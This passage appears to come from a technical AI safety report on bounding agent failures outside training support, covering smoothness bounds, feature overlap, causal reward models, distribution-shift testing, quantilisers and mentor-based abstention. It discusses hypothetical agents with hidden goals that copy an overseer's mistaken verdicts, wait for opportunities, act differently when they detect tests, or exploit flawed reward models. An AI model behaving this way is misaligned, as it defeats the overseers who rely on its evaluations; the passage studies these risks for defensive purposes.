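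Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, avoid having to choose L by making a stronger assumption. They assume that, in every direction, the outcome's slope outside the support stays between the smallest and largest slopes inside it, and they use those two slopes to compute the bounds. When both slopes are positive, the method can predict that failures will keep rising, which a Lipschitz bound alone cannot do.

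Suppose an agent's failure rate on a task of h hours is 0.01 × h² percent, and training covers tasks of up to 10 hours. The failure rate is 1% at 10 hours, and its slope on the support runs from 0 to 0.2 percentage points per hour. If the slope is assumed to stay in that range beyond the support, the failure rate on a 20-hour task must be between 1% and 3%. The true rate is 4%, because the slope keeps increasing after 10 hours. A second-order version of the method limits how fast the slope can change instead of the slope itself, and in this example it gives exactly 4%. An analyst with data only on tasks of up to 10 hours can't be sure which version to use, since a failure rate that rose at a constant slope after that point would fit the same data.

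### Agents that change abruptly

These methods bound an outcome, such as how often an agent fails, and do not infer its goal. Suppose that, for the code-checking agent, subtly broken code is at distance 0.5 from the code in training. If the agent is an evaluation simulator, which repeats the engineer's verdict, its failure rate would rise from 1% to 100% over that distance, which requires an L of at least 1.98. Choosing a small L, such as 0.2, therefore assumes the answer to the question about the agent's goal, because it rules out an evaluation simulator.

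The distance measure is also a choice. In Santos-Grueiro's simulation of a grid with deadly lava, the reckless agent failed in about 97% of the episodes without guardrails and almost never in the others. If the distance between having guardrails and not having them is 1, L must be at least about 0.97. If distance is instead the share of pixels that differ between two images, removing the guardrails might change very few pixels, and L would have to be much larger. Koo and colleagues measure distance only to the nearest supported point in the same discrete category. If "no guardrails" is a category that testing never included, it contains no supported point, so there is no bound.

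Smoothness bounds are harder to use for language models, whose inputs have very many dimensions. Khan and colleagues warn that most points in such a space are far apart, which makes the bounds loose. Estimating the bounds also takes more data. With d variables, the squared error of the best possible method shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−2/(d+2)), where n is the number of data points. Halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data with eight variables, and about two quadrillion times as much with a hundred. Measuring distance in a few learned features would help if those features keep everything that affects failure.

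Even a goal that varies smoothly can lead to abrupt behaviour. An agent that always takes the better of two actions switches completely at the point where their values cross, so no finite L holds there. Randomness softens the switch. Under the Boltzmann model, let β measure how strongly the agent favours actions with higher value, and suppose that the difference in value between the right action and the wrong one changes by at most K per unit of distance. The agent's failure rate then satisfies a Lipschitz cap of

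L = β × K / 4,

because the curve that turns a difference in value into a probability is never steeper than β/4. With a K of 0.1, a β of 8 gives an L of 0.2. An agent with a β of 80 makes far fewer random mistakes, but its L is 2, which is too large to improve on the no-assumption bounds in the 5% example. The more consistently an agent pursues its goal, the less a smoothness assumption can guarantee about it.

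The failure rate can also jump when the agent's behaviour doesn't change. Changing "<" to "<=" in a correct program may break it, though only one character differs. An agent that calls both versions correct would then be wrong about the second. So even a proven limit on how fast a network's outputs change would not limit how fast its failure rate changes.

Smoothness is a more credible assumption when deployment differs from training only in degree. An agent trained on tasks of up to 10 hours will probably make ordinary mistakes at a similar rate on 11-hour tasks. The same reasoning provides little assurance about an agent that waits for an opportunity, because the opportunity may arise all at once.

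### Evidence for a value of L

Slopes inside the support can show that a proposed L is too small, but not that it is large enough. Khan and colleagues call the steepest slope there only a lower bound on L, because the outcome may be much less smooth elsewhere. Even that bound depends on how the analyst fits the model. Khan and colleagues recommend smooth models to keep L moderate, so a gentle slope may partly reflect the choice of model. Koo and colleagues say that it is generally impossible to verify whether a given L is large enough.

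Slopes on the support can't distinguish between two possible goals that require the same behaviour throughout training, because both goals produce the same slopes there. For example, if the failure rate is 1% everywhere in training, every slope is zero, and Pfister and Bühlmann's bounds would give a failure rate of exactly 1% everywhere else, whether the agent is honest or an evaluation simulator.

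Better evidence has to come from outside the training support. Developers could train similar agents while leaving out a known kind of situation, then measure how quickly failures increase with distance into that region. This would support a value of L for ordinary mistakes, as long as the new agent resembles the earlier ones. It would be weaker evidence about hidden goals, since a more capable agent might have a goal that none of the earlier agents had.

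Developers can also test the agent itself in simulated versions of the missing situations. In the 5% example, the 2% limit holds for any L up to 0.2 divided by the distance to the nearest tested input. If simulation reduced that distance from 0.5 to 0.1 and the agent still failed only 1% of the time, the limit would hold for any L up to 2, rather than 0.4. An agent that failed every time in the remaining gaps would need an L of at least 9.9.

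For subtly broken code, such tests require someone who can label the simulated snippets correctly. They also require that the agent can't tell simulation from deployment. If it can, every simulated case has a feature that no real case has, and simulating more cases doesn't reduce the distance between simulated and real cases along that feature.

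## The case for measuring support in features

Almost every long prompt an agent receives is new, so measuring support over exact texts doesn't work. No dataset would be large enough to contain most possible 500-word prompts, even if each had some tiny chance of appearing in training. Smoothness bounds help only if a tested prompt is close to the new one. The alternative is to describe each text by a few features, such as topic, length and accuracy, and require only that training included the same combination of features.

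### Why more variables make overlap harder

A fuller description of each situation makes overlap less likely. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, study a condition called strict overlap. They compare treated and untreated people, but the mathematics is the same for training and deployment. Suppose we mix equal numbers of situations from each, and let e(x) be the probability that a situation with description x came from deployment. Strict overlap requires

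η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η

for some fixed η above zero. An η of 0.1 keeps the density ratio between 1/9 and 9.

If the description consists of p independent variables, each with a standard deviation of 1, strict overlap limits the average difference between their training and deployment means to

√(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / √p.

With an η of 0.1, the limit is about 2.67 standard deviations for one variable, 0.27 for a hundred and 0.027 for ten thousand. It shrinks towards zero as variables are added because a classifier can combine many small differences to identify where a situation came from, and under strict overlap no classifier can be right more than 90% of the time. The limit can stay above zero only if the variables are so correlated that a few underlying factors explain nearly all their variation.

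The condition can be too strict even for a single variable. If the variable follows a normal distribution in both training and deployment, strict overlap holds only if the two distributions are identical, because otherwise the density ratio goes to zero or infinity in the tails. This hardly matters in one dimension, where a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the means pushes the ratio above 9 only for values more than 22 standard deviations above the training mean. But with ten thousand such independent variables, the mean of their sum shifts by 10 of the sum's standard deviations, and the ratio exceeds 9 in almost every deployment situation.

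A guarantee about deployment needs only the upper limit on the ratio, but extra variables can also make that limit very large. If each variable has the same mean in both settings but is twice as spread out in training, the ratio at the mean is 2 for one variable and about a million for twenty.

Recording everything relevant therefore makes overlap harder to achieve. However, according to a theorem in the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), overlap in a shorter summary is enough if the average outcomes depend on the full description only through that summary.

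### Preferences as outcomes

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applies this idea to reward models, which are networks that learn from human comparisons to score responses. Developers then train a language model to produce responses with high scores. In causal terms, the treatment is a prompt with two candidate responses, and the outcome is a label recording which response the person preferred. The aim is to predict how people would label texts they haven't seen.

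Three standard assumptions would be enough:

- **Consistency:** the recorded label is the one the person would give to that comparison.
- **Unconfoundedness:** which comparison a person sees is independent of what they would prefer.
- **Positivity:** every possible prompt and pair of responses has some chance of appearing.

The third is hopeless for raw text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two others:

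- **Latent sufficiency:** the reward depends on the texts only through certain features, some belonging to the prompt alone and others to the response in the context of the prompt.
- **Latent positivity:** every combination of prompt features and features of the two responses has some chance of appearing.

Their Proposition 2 then states that

average preference for a new comparison = average label among training comparisons with the same features.

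Latent sufficiency implies that people would judge the new texts as they judge other texts with the same features. Latent positivity ensures that training can include such texts, unconfoundedness ensures that the people who saw them are representative, and consistency ensures that their labels record their preferences. For example, if 70% of people in training preferred the shorter of two accurate summaries, and no other feature matters, the same share should prefer the shorter of two accurate summaries of a new article.

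The prompt's features matter because they can change what people want from a response. For instance, the ideal length of a summary differs from that of a short story. A prompt feature that added the same amount to both responses' rewards would cancel out of the comparison.

### A missing combination

Suppose that only two features of an answer affect people's preferences, its accuracy and its tone. The AI that wrote the training answers hedged whenever it was unsure, so none of its confident answers were inaccurate. Reward models usually assume that the probability of preferring one response to another is

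1 / (1 + e^(−difference in reward)),

which is the Boltzmann model for two options. If a hedged inaccurate answer has a reward of 0, a hedged accurate one 1 and a confident accurate one 2, the training data fit both reward functions below. They differ only in the reward for a confident inaccurate answer, which is 1 in the first and −2 in the second.

| Comparison | Share preferring the first answer, if accuracy and confidence add up | Share preferring the first answer, if people hate confident errors |
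|---|---|---|
| Confident accurate or hedged accurate | 73% | 73% |
| Confident accurate or hedged inaccurate | 88% | 88% |
| Hedged accurate or hedged inaccurate | 73% | 73% |
| Confident accurate or confident inaccurate | 73% | 98% |
| Hedged accurate or confident inaccurate | 50% | 95% |
| Hedged inaccurate or confident inaccurate | 27% | 88% |

The data identify the first three preferences but none of the last three, however many people give labels. No label in the data supports the assumption that the effects of accuracy and confidence add up, though an analyst could still make it.

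If two combinations of features are missing from the data, it may be unclear even why people chose as they did. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of teaching a robot arm to pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one. A reward model can fit all the labels by scoring redness, and might then favour a small red box over a large blue one. This is an example of causal confusion, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies what people want but is not the reason they want it.

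### Correlated features and self-written prompts

Features are rarely perfectly correlated in practice, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested weaker correlations. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and used it to label 15,000 comparisons for each training set. They trained reward models on only the texts and labels, then tested them on new comparisons with the same correlation as in training, and on comparisons in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

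| Correlation in training | Accuracy at the same correlation | Accuracy when the features conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on familiar comparisons barely changes as the correlation rises, so an ordinary test would not reveal the growing weakness. The 0.6 row is probably the most realistic, since the correlation in the whole dataset is 0.63. Conflicting features reduce accuracy by 4.8 points even without any correlation, so the correlation explains only part of the gap. Comparisons with conflicting features are presumably harder because the two responses tend to have similar rewards.

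Only comparisons where the two features conflict show how much each one matters. When one response is better on both, any positive weights give the same label. If the score differences were normally distributed, the features would conflict in half of all comparisons at a correlation of 0, but in only 14% at 0.9. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that this scarcity of conflicts is only a practical violation of positivity.

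A further problem arises when people write their own prompts, because what they ask may be related to what they like. Medical experts ask about niche topics and tend to prefer detailed answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their labels may learn to favor jargon for everyone who asks about those topics. Correcting for this requires knowing who the experts are. It also requires overlap within each group, so that some experts judge ordinary questions and some laypeople judge niche ones.

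Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect using HH-RLHF, a dataset with one set of prompts judged for helpfulness and another judged for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added artificial labels for each set under the other objective. Across 30,000 training comparisons, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often the kind of prompt matched the objective used for judging. The reward models were given the objective, which the simple model took as one more input. The adversarial model had a separate output for each objective, and its training discouraged it from keeping features that would reveal the objective. The table gives the models' accuracy on mismatched comparisons, such as a prompt from the harmlessness set judged for helpfulness.

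| Share of training prompts that match the objective | Simple model | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.5% |

The adversarial design helps as long as training includes some mismatched comparisons. When there are none, it does slightly worse than the simple model, though it still scores 68.4% on matched comparisons. A better architecture can therefore get better results from scarce data, but in this experiment it did not compensate for the complete absence of one kind of comparison.

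### Choosing the features

Nobody has a complete list of the features that affect human preferences, and leaving one out can ruin a reward model. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot to feed a patient using a reward model learned from comparisons. The robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model had all the relevant information, but only 4% when the reward model had no information about the food. In that case, it brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so only the reward model needed it.

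Including every feature is not safe either. In another task, a robot arm got steadily worse at reaching a target as the researchers gave the reward model more irrelevant features, such as the speed of the arm's joints.

Features learned by a neural network can also eliminate overlap. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, consider whether polite emails get faster replies. An analyst who adjusts for the whole text has no overlap, because the text determines whether the email is polite. Gui and Veitch instead reduce each email to two predicted reply times, one if it is polite and one if it is rude. This discards whatever affects only politeness, and works if overlap holds for what remains.

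Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) prove a limit on overlap for any such representation in *The Confounder Trap*. If the best possible classifier can predict the treatment from the representation with an error rate of R, then at most a share R/α of documents have a treatment probability between α and 1 − α. With an error rate of 1% and an α of 0.1, at most 10% of documents have a treatment probability between 0.1 and 0.9. To address this, they propose hiding the words that define the treatment, such as "loved" and "hated" in product reviews, before the network learns its features. They warn against removing everything that predicts the treatment, because that would also remove the common causes the analyst needs to adjust for.

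Training data can show that a list of features is insufficient if people judge two groups of texts differently although their recorded features are the same. They cannot show that a list is sufficient, because omitting a feature that never varied in training produces no such discrepancy. For example, every training answer might have been for an adult. This gap can violate either latent sufficiency or latent positivity, depending on whether the analyst lists the reader's age. If age is omitted, latent sufficiency may fail when children start using the system. If it is included, latent positivity fails because no training comparison involved a child.

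Longer lists also bring back the problem of dimension. With three yes-or-no features for the prompt and five for each response, latent positivity covers 8,192 combinations. With ten for the prompt and twenty for each response, it covers more than a million billion. Reward models can still make predictions for combinations absent from the data, but only under some assumption about structure, such as that the features' effects add up.

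### Collecting the missing comparisons

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that developers should collect preference data by targeted intervention, instead of recording whatever comparisons users happen to produce. Developers would generate pairs of responses that differ in one chosen feature, concentrate on cases where the reward model is uncertain, and ask people for their reasons. In the example of accuracy and tone, they could have an AI write confident inaccurate answers and ask people to compare them with hedged inaccurate ones. One of the two reward functions predicts that 27% of people would prefer the hedged answer, and the other predicts 88%. This one kind of comparison would identify the missing reward, which would determine the other two unknown preferences.

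Their paper does not test such pairs, but its second experiment gives indirect support. Giving a tenth of people the other kind of prompt raised the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched comparisons from 53.5% to 58.9%, and assigning prompts at random raised it to 63.7%.

Changing exactly one feature of a text is difficult. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal edits of this kind intractable and approximates them by having a language model change one attribute of an answer and as little else as possible. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) also checks each pair of responses by comparing how much they differ on the intended criterion with how much they differ in overall quality. For the same amount of data, pairs that scored well on this check consistently produced better results than pairs that scored badly.

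Stated reasons can help when features always occur together. In the robot example, "because it picks up the large box" rules out colour as the explanation. Hwang and colleagues train a reward model to account for each preference using the part of its representation that matches the stated reason. In tests after a shift, such as swapping the colours of large and small objects, their model was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives.

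Other researchers try to do without new data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to separate features that affect preferences from those that don't. But if size and colour coincide in every comparison and nobody gives a reason for their choice, the labels alone aren't enough to tell which of the two affects preferences.

Intervention is also limited because developers can vary only the features they have thought of, and labelers must be able to judge the results. The engineer can't judge subtly broken code.

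### From the reward model to the agent

Proposition 2 concerns what people prefer. An agent trained on an accurate reward model may still behave badly, because training changes which responses the reward model has to score. Tien and colleagues demonstrated this with 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks:

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of robot trained on learned reward | Success of robot trained on true reward |
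|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the unsuccessful robot scored higher on the learned reward than the successful one, so the failures did not come from poor optimisation. In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the patient, so a lower position along one axis usually meant it was closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to score that position instead of the distance, and the robot earned extra reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on familiar data led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

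Latent positivity therefore has to cover the responses that the trained agent will produce, including unusual ones that score well. Suppose a reward model has learned to add separate rewards for accuracy and confidence, although people hate confident errors. An agent that doesn't know an answer then earns a reward of 1 for guessing confidently and 0 for hedging, so training pushes it towards confident errors, the one combination that nobody has judged.

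Even a perfect reward model would not determine the agent's goal. Tien and colleagues distinguish their results from goal misgeneralisation, which can happen even when the agent receives the correct reward throughout training. A feature-based guarantee about the agent would need latent sufficiency and latent positivity to hold for its behaviour, and the relevant features may differ from those that matter for the reward model. For example, signs that a prompt is part of a test may not affect which answer people prefer, but they may change what the agent does.

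An analyst studying the code-checking agent might leave out the feature that records whether the engineer would misjudge the code. If every combination of the remaining features had support, the analyst would wrongly conclude that the training data covers subtly broken code.

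## The case for refusing to act outside the support

Using smoothness, causal diagrams or shared features to extend a guarantee requires an assumption about situations that training never produced. A developer who trusts none of these assumptions can instead limit the guarantee to situations within the training support and stop the agent from acting outside it.

### Trimming

Statisticians narrow their conclusions in a similar way when they trim a study. They estimate each person's probability of receiving the treatment, drop everyone whose probability is close to 0 or 1 (a common rule keeps those between 0.1 and 0.9), and estimate the treatment's effect only in the people who remain.

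Trimming makes the estimate more stable but changes the population it describes. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points among the 80% of patients with good overlap. Doctors never give it to the other 20%, half of whom recover without it. The trimmed estimate of 10 points is correct for the 80%, but the average effect across all patients could be anything from −2 to 18 points. Doctors also still have to choose a treatment for the excluded patients, and the trimmed estimate doesn't help them do that.

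A deployed agent can refuse requests that its guarantee doesn't cover. The agent in the earlier example fails on 1% of supported requests, and 5% of all its requests are unsupported. If it refuses every unsupported request, it fails on 0.95% of all requests, compared with up to 5.95% under the no-assumption bounds. The drawback is that 5% of requests go unanswered or have to be handled by a human. If the check for support misses a tenth of the unsupported requests, the upper bound on failures rises to 1.45%.

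Refusal reduces the number of situations in which a bad goal could do harm. It does not reveal or change the agent's goal, so the resulting guarantee is about behaviour.

### Accept or reject

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, turn this idea into a formal framework. A learner receives labelled examples from training and unlabelled examples from deployment, such as code snippets with verdicts and code snippets without them. It then either rejects or returns a predictor. It must satisfy two conditions with high probability:

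- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, its predictor's error rate in deployment is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the inputs have the same distribution in training and deployment, the learner accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could meet the definition by always rejecting. The definition does not restrict the deployment inputs, but its basic version assumes that a single rule from a known class gives the correct labels in both training and deployment.

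That assumption can extend a guarantee beyond the support. Suppose the correct rule flags every task whose risk score exceeds some threshold, and the training data show that the threshold lies between 40 and 42. Every threshold in that range flags a task with a score of 200, even if no training task scored above 100. The learner only needs to check what fraction of deployment tasks score between 40 and 42, the range Klivans and colleagues would call the disagreement region. If 1% do, the error rate is at most 1%.

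For some kinds of rule, finding a small enough disagreement region takes far too much data. Another method computes the averages of the input variables and of their products in training and in deployment, and rejects the deployment data if these averages differ too much. It works for rules that fit tightly between two simple polynomials. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the averages match, two polynomials that nearly agree in training also nearly agree in deployment.

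A learner of this kind could detect the ambiguity in the code-checking example. The honest rule and the rule that repeats the engineer's verdict agree on every training snippet, but they disagree on the 5% of deployment snippets that are subtly broken. If the class contains both rules and ε is 1%, no predictor can be within 1% of both, so the learner has to reject, which it can do without labels for the broken snippets.

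### The best joint error

Often no rule in the class is right about everything. Klivans and colleagues then use the best joint error,

λ = the smallest value of (training error of f + deployment error of f) over all rules f in the class.

The certified error becomes a constant multiple of λ, plus ε. They prove that no learner can avoid some such dependence on λ.

λ includes errors on deployment examples that nobody has labelled, so a developer can only assume that λ is small, meaning that at least one rule in the class works well in both training and deployment. If every rule in the class is too simple to recognise subtle faults, they will all pass subtly broken code. The rules may then agree about every deployment snippet, so the learner need not reject any. If the best rule makes no errors in training but errs on 5% of deployment snippets, λ is 5%. The certificate is still true, but a developer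 who assumed λ was zero would wrongly expect almost no errors.

The test can reveal disagreement between the rules in a class, but not a mistake they all share. Adding more complex rules to the class can lower λ, but it also gives the rules more ways to disagree, so the learner has to reject more often.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to neural networks that predict numbers. The certified error is the sum of the lowest training error in the class, λ and ε. The result needs no assumption about the deployment inputs, but the paper proves that some limit on the size of the deployment labels is necessary, much as no-assumption bounds need a known maximum.

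The algorithm runs in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and suitably bounded training inputs. For a broader class of networks with k units in the first hidden layer and t layers, the guaranteed running time is exponential in roughly k^1.5 × 2^(t−1) / ε. Each extra layer doubles that exponent, so the method is far from practical for a large language model.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposes a target that the learner can measure without deployment labels. The shift multiaccuracy error of a predictor h is the largest value, over all rules f in the class, of

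(how often h and f disagree in deployment) − (training error of f).

If h repeats the engineer's verdicts and f is the honest rule, they disagree on 5% of deployment snippets and f makes no training errors. The shift multiaccuracy error of h is therefore at least 5%, and the developer can tell from this that there is a problem.

This measure also limits the true error. Let f* be the rule that achieves the best joint error.

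1. The deployment error of h is at most the deployment error of f* plus how often h and f* disagree in deployment.
2. That disagreement is at most the training error of f* plus the shift multiaccuracy error of h.
3. The two errors of f* add up to λ, so the deployment error of h is at most λ plus its shift multiaccuracy error.

The standard certificate was λ plus the lowest training error in the class, plus ε. If the distribution doesn't shift and the best rule in the class is wrong 2% of the time, λ is 4%. The standard certificate is then 6% plus ε, and the new one is 4% plus ε.

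The improvement does not remove λ, and Stavropoulos notes that λ generally cannot be estimated without deployment labels. Reweighting the training data to resemble deployment can increase λ without any visible sign.

### Capping the density ratio

A developer can also let an agent act while limiting how far it departs from behaviour that people already trust. A quantiliser, an idea due to the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as those a careful human assistant might take. It ranks the actions by estimated utility and samples from the top fraction q of that distribution. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so for any cost that is never negative,

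expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted distribution.

With a q of 0.01, the factor is 100, so if the human would do something disastrous once in a million choices, the quantiliser does so at most once in ten thousand. The developer doesn't need to know which actions are disastrous. The worst case occurs if all the disastrous actions rank in the top 1%, which could happen if the utility estimate overrates them.

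The factor grows quickly when an agent makes many choices. If the agent quantilises three successive actions separately, sampling each from the top 1%, a sequence of actions can become 100³, or a million, times as likely. Sampling from the top 1% of complete plans keeps the factor at 100, but requires a trusted distribution over complete plans. The bound also requires the distribution to be trustworthy in the situation at hand. A model that imitates careful humans in training may imitate them badly in a situation that training could not produce.

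Offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed dataset, uses a similar ratio to measure how well the data cover a policy. For each combination of state and action, the ratio is how often the policy would visit it divided by how often it appears in the data. The policy is well covered if the largest ratio is small. Requiring good coverage of every possible policy is very demanding, because the dataset must include even the actions that no sensible policy would take.

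Pessimism weakens this requirement. The algorithm scores each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data, then chooses the policy with the highest score. For any other policy π,

true value of the chosen policy ≥ its score ≥ score of π.

If the data cover one good policy well, that policy's score is close to its true value, so the chosen policy must be nearly as good or better. This holds even if the data cover the other policies poorly. In the earlier choice between option A and the unseen option C, a pessimistic algorithm also picks A, because C may be worth nothing.

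Developers who train language models on human preferences usually penalise departures from a reference model. The standard penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the density ratio between the trained model and the reference model, so it does not cap the ratio. Suppose the reference model gives harmful responses a total probability of one in a billion and the trained model gives them 1%. The ratio for harmful responses is ten million, but the divergence can be as low as 0.15. A quantiliser with a q of 0.01 has a divergence of about 4.6, although its ratio never exceeds 100.

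Coverage matters even more when training uses only a fixed set of response pairs, as in direct preference optimisation. The loss depends only on the probabilities of responses in those pairs, so it does not directly stop the model from moving probability to responses outside them.

### Asking a mentor

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut argues that an agent in an unfamiliar situation should ask for help or take a safe fallback action. The agent cannot rely on trial and error instead when mistakes are permanent. If one untried action leads to lasting success and another to lasting disaster, the agent cannot tell which is which without trying one.

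*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that makes T decisions, each with some chance of causing a catastrophe. The agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. The main assumption, local generalisation, resembles a Lipschitz bound. If the agent copies what the mentor would do in a different situation, the risk changes by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

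This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps can face an environment where it almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. Their construction divides the situations into many small sections and makes the right action in each section independent of the others. Suppose L is 1 and the agent makes a million decisions across 10,000 sections of equal size, but asks for help only 100 times. Each wrong guess adds at most 0.005% to the risk, but the agent guesses wrong in about half the sections, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million.

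A guarantee is possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. For some classes, the inputs must also be "σ-smooth", meaning that no set of situations is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed baseline distribution. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but asks for help unless a sufficiently similar past request supports its next action. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity threshold limits the harm from each one. As the number of steps T grows, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero.

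The share of steps on which an agent asks for help can approach zero very slowly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound on this share that falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the bound after a million steps is about 3% if n is 1, but 53% if n is 10. The algorithm also has to compute the distances between situations exactly, which Plaut considers unrealistic.

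### A coin in the wrong place

Experiments with the video game CoinRun show how hard it can be for an agent to ask for help at the right time. In training, the coin is always at the right end of the level. Agents learn to run to the right-hand wall, and they often ignore the coin when researchers move it. The training data has a structural gap because it includes no levels with the coin in the middle. Those levels would distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the wall.

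*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested, on 1,000 levels each, several methods for deciding when such an agent should request help from another agent trained with moved coins. Every method collected more coins than the unaided agent. But the agents that asked when they were unsure of their next action mostly did so at the far wall, after passing the coin, and they did worse than agents that asked at random moments. Agents that used a detector to ask when an observation was unusual did only about as well as those that asked at random.

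To find out what a better rule could achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules directly on levels with moved coins. With a rule that received the game image, the agent asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With a rule that received only the original agent's internal representation, it asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and tended to ask near ledges. The internal representation apparently did not include the coin, so no method that used only this representation could detect that the coin had moved.

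Plaut reports a 2026 follow-up by Pavel Czempin and colleagues, in which the mentor, once asked for help, takes over for the rest of the level. One of the two best methods asks for help with a fixed probability at each step. The other asks when the agent's most likely action has a low probability. More sophisticated detectors did not beat a baseline that chose levels for the mentor at random before they began.

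The fixed-probability heuristic beat those detectors even though it detects nothing about the coin. With a 1% chance of asking for help at each step, it asks in about 40% of levels that last 50 steps and in over 99% of those that last 500. An agent that happens to get the coin finishes early, while one that misses it keeps going until help arrives. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall is harmless. An agent whose wrong goal led it to delete files could do all the damage before asking for help.

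### Costs and fallbacks

Refusals make an agent less useful, and the cases it refuses may be the ones where people most need help. The loss is especially large when a learner rejects a whole deployment, because it then refuses supported requests along with unsupported ones. The PQ learning framework instead lets the learner abstain on particular regions, provided those regions are rare in training. Klivans and colleagues show that any solution to PQ learning also solves the problem they study. However, the general algorithms for PQ learning require solving other learning problems that researchers believe are hard even for simple classes.

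*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) reduces unnecessary rejections with learners that must also accept many harmless shifts, including some deployment distributions very different from training. These learners work for certain geometric rules and use what training reveals about where a rule's boundary lies, since deployment data can be far from the training data without being near that boundary. The method also separates training from testing, so a user with little computing power can check a predictor that someone else trained.

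Evidence from language models suggests that an agent can be more cautious with little loss of helpfulness. Plaut describes an experiment in which 12 models used tools to attempt 144 simulated tasks, and another language model scored their safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Detailed instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The experiment did not include a prompt that encouraged safety without mentioning quitting, so quitting itself may not explain the improvement. It also did not test whether the models recognised situations outside their training support.

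Quitting is only safe if the situation it leaves behind is safe. A coffee robot can usually stop safely, but a car on a motorway cannot, and an agent that stops halfway through replacing a database may leave it unusable. Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent can learn without a mentor when to act, by starting with familiar situations and gradually exploring others nearby. But they assume that abstaining always earns zero reward, that rewards for acting do not fall suddenly as situations become less familiar, and that situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution.

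Where stopping is dangerous, an agent can defer to a mentor instead, but the mentor may respond too slowly or give bad advice. The guarantees compare the agent with the mentor, so an agent that refers subtly broken code to a fallible engineer can satisfy them while repeating the engineer's mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application altogether. This reply is consistent, but it gives up the agent's benefits as well as its risks.

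### Actions that lead off the support

An agent's own actions can create unfamiliar situations. If each step has a 1% chance of taking it outside the support, it will leave the support in about 63% of 100-step tasks. If it refuses at that point, it may be too late to undo the earlier steps. Tests on unlabelled deployment data have the same problem, because data collected while humans did the job may not include the situations the agent will create. The developer therefore needs data from the agent itself, perhaps from a closely supervised trial.

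Some earlier guarantees compare an agent with the best behaviour available from the state it has reached. An agent that has caused an irreversible disaster can still do perfectly by that standard, because nothing it does afterwards makes any difference. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) instead compare the agent's total reward with that of a mentor who starts from the same state and follows a separate path. Their algorithm brings the agent's average shortfall per step towards zero, even if some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the environment.

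The algorithm achieves this by asking before it acts in an unfamiliar state. The proof treats a step towards worse states as a kind of catastrophe, so local generalisation must also apply to the risk of such steps. If two states look alike but the same action is harmless in one and irreversible in the other, the agent may not ask in time.

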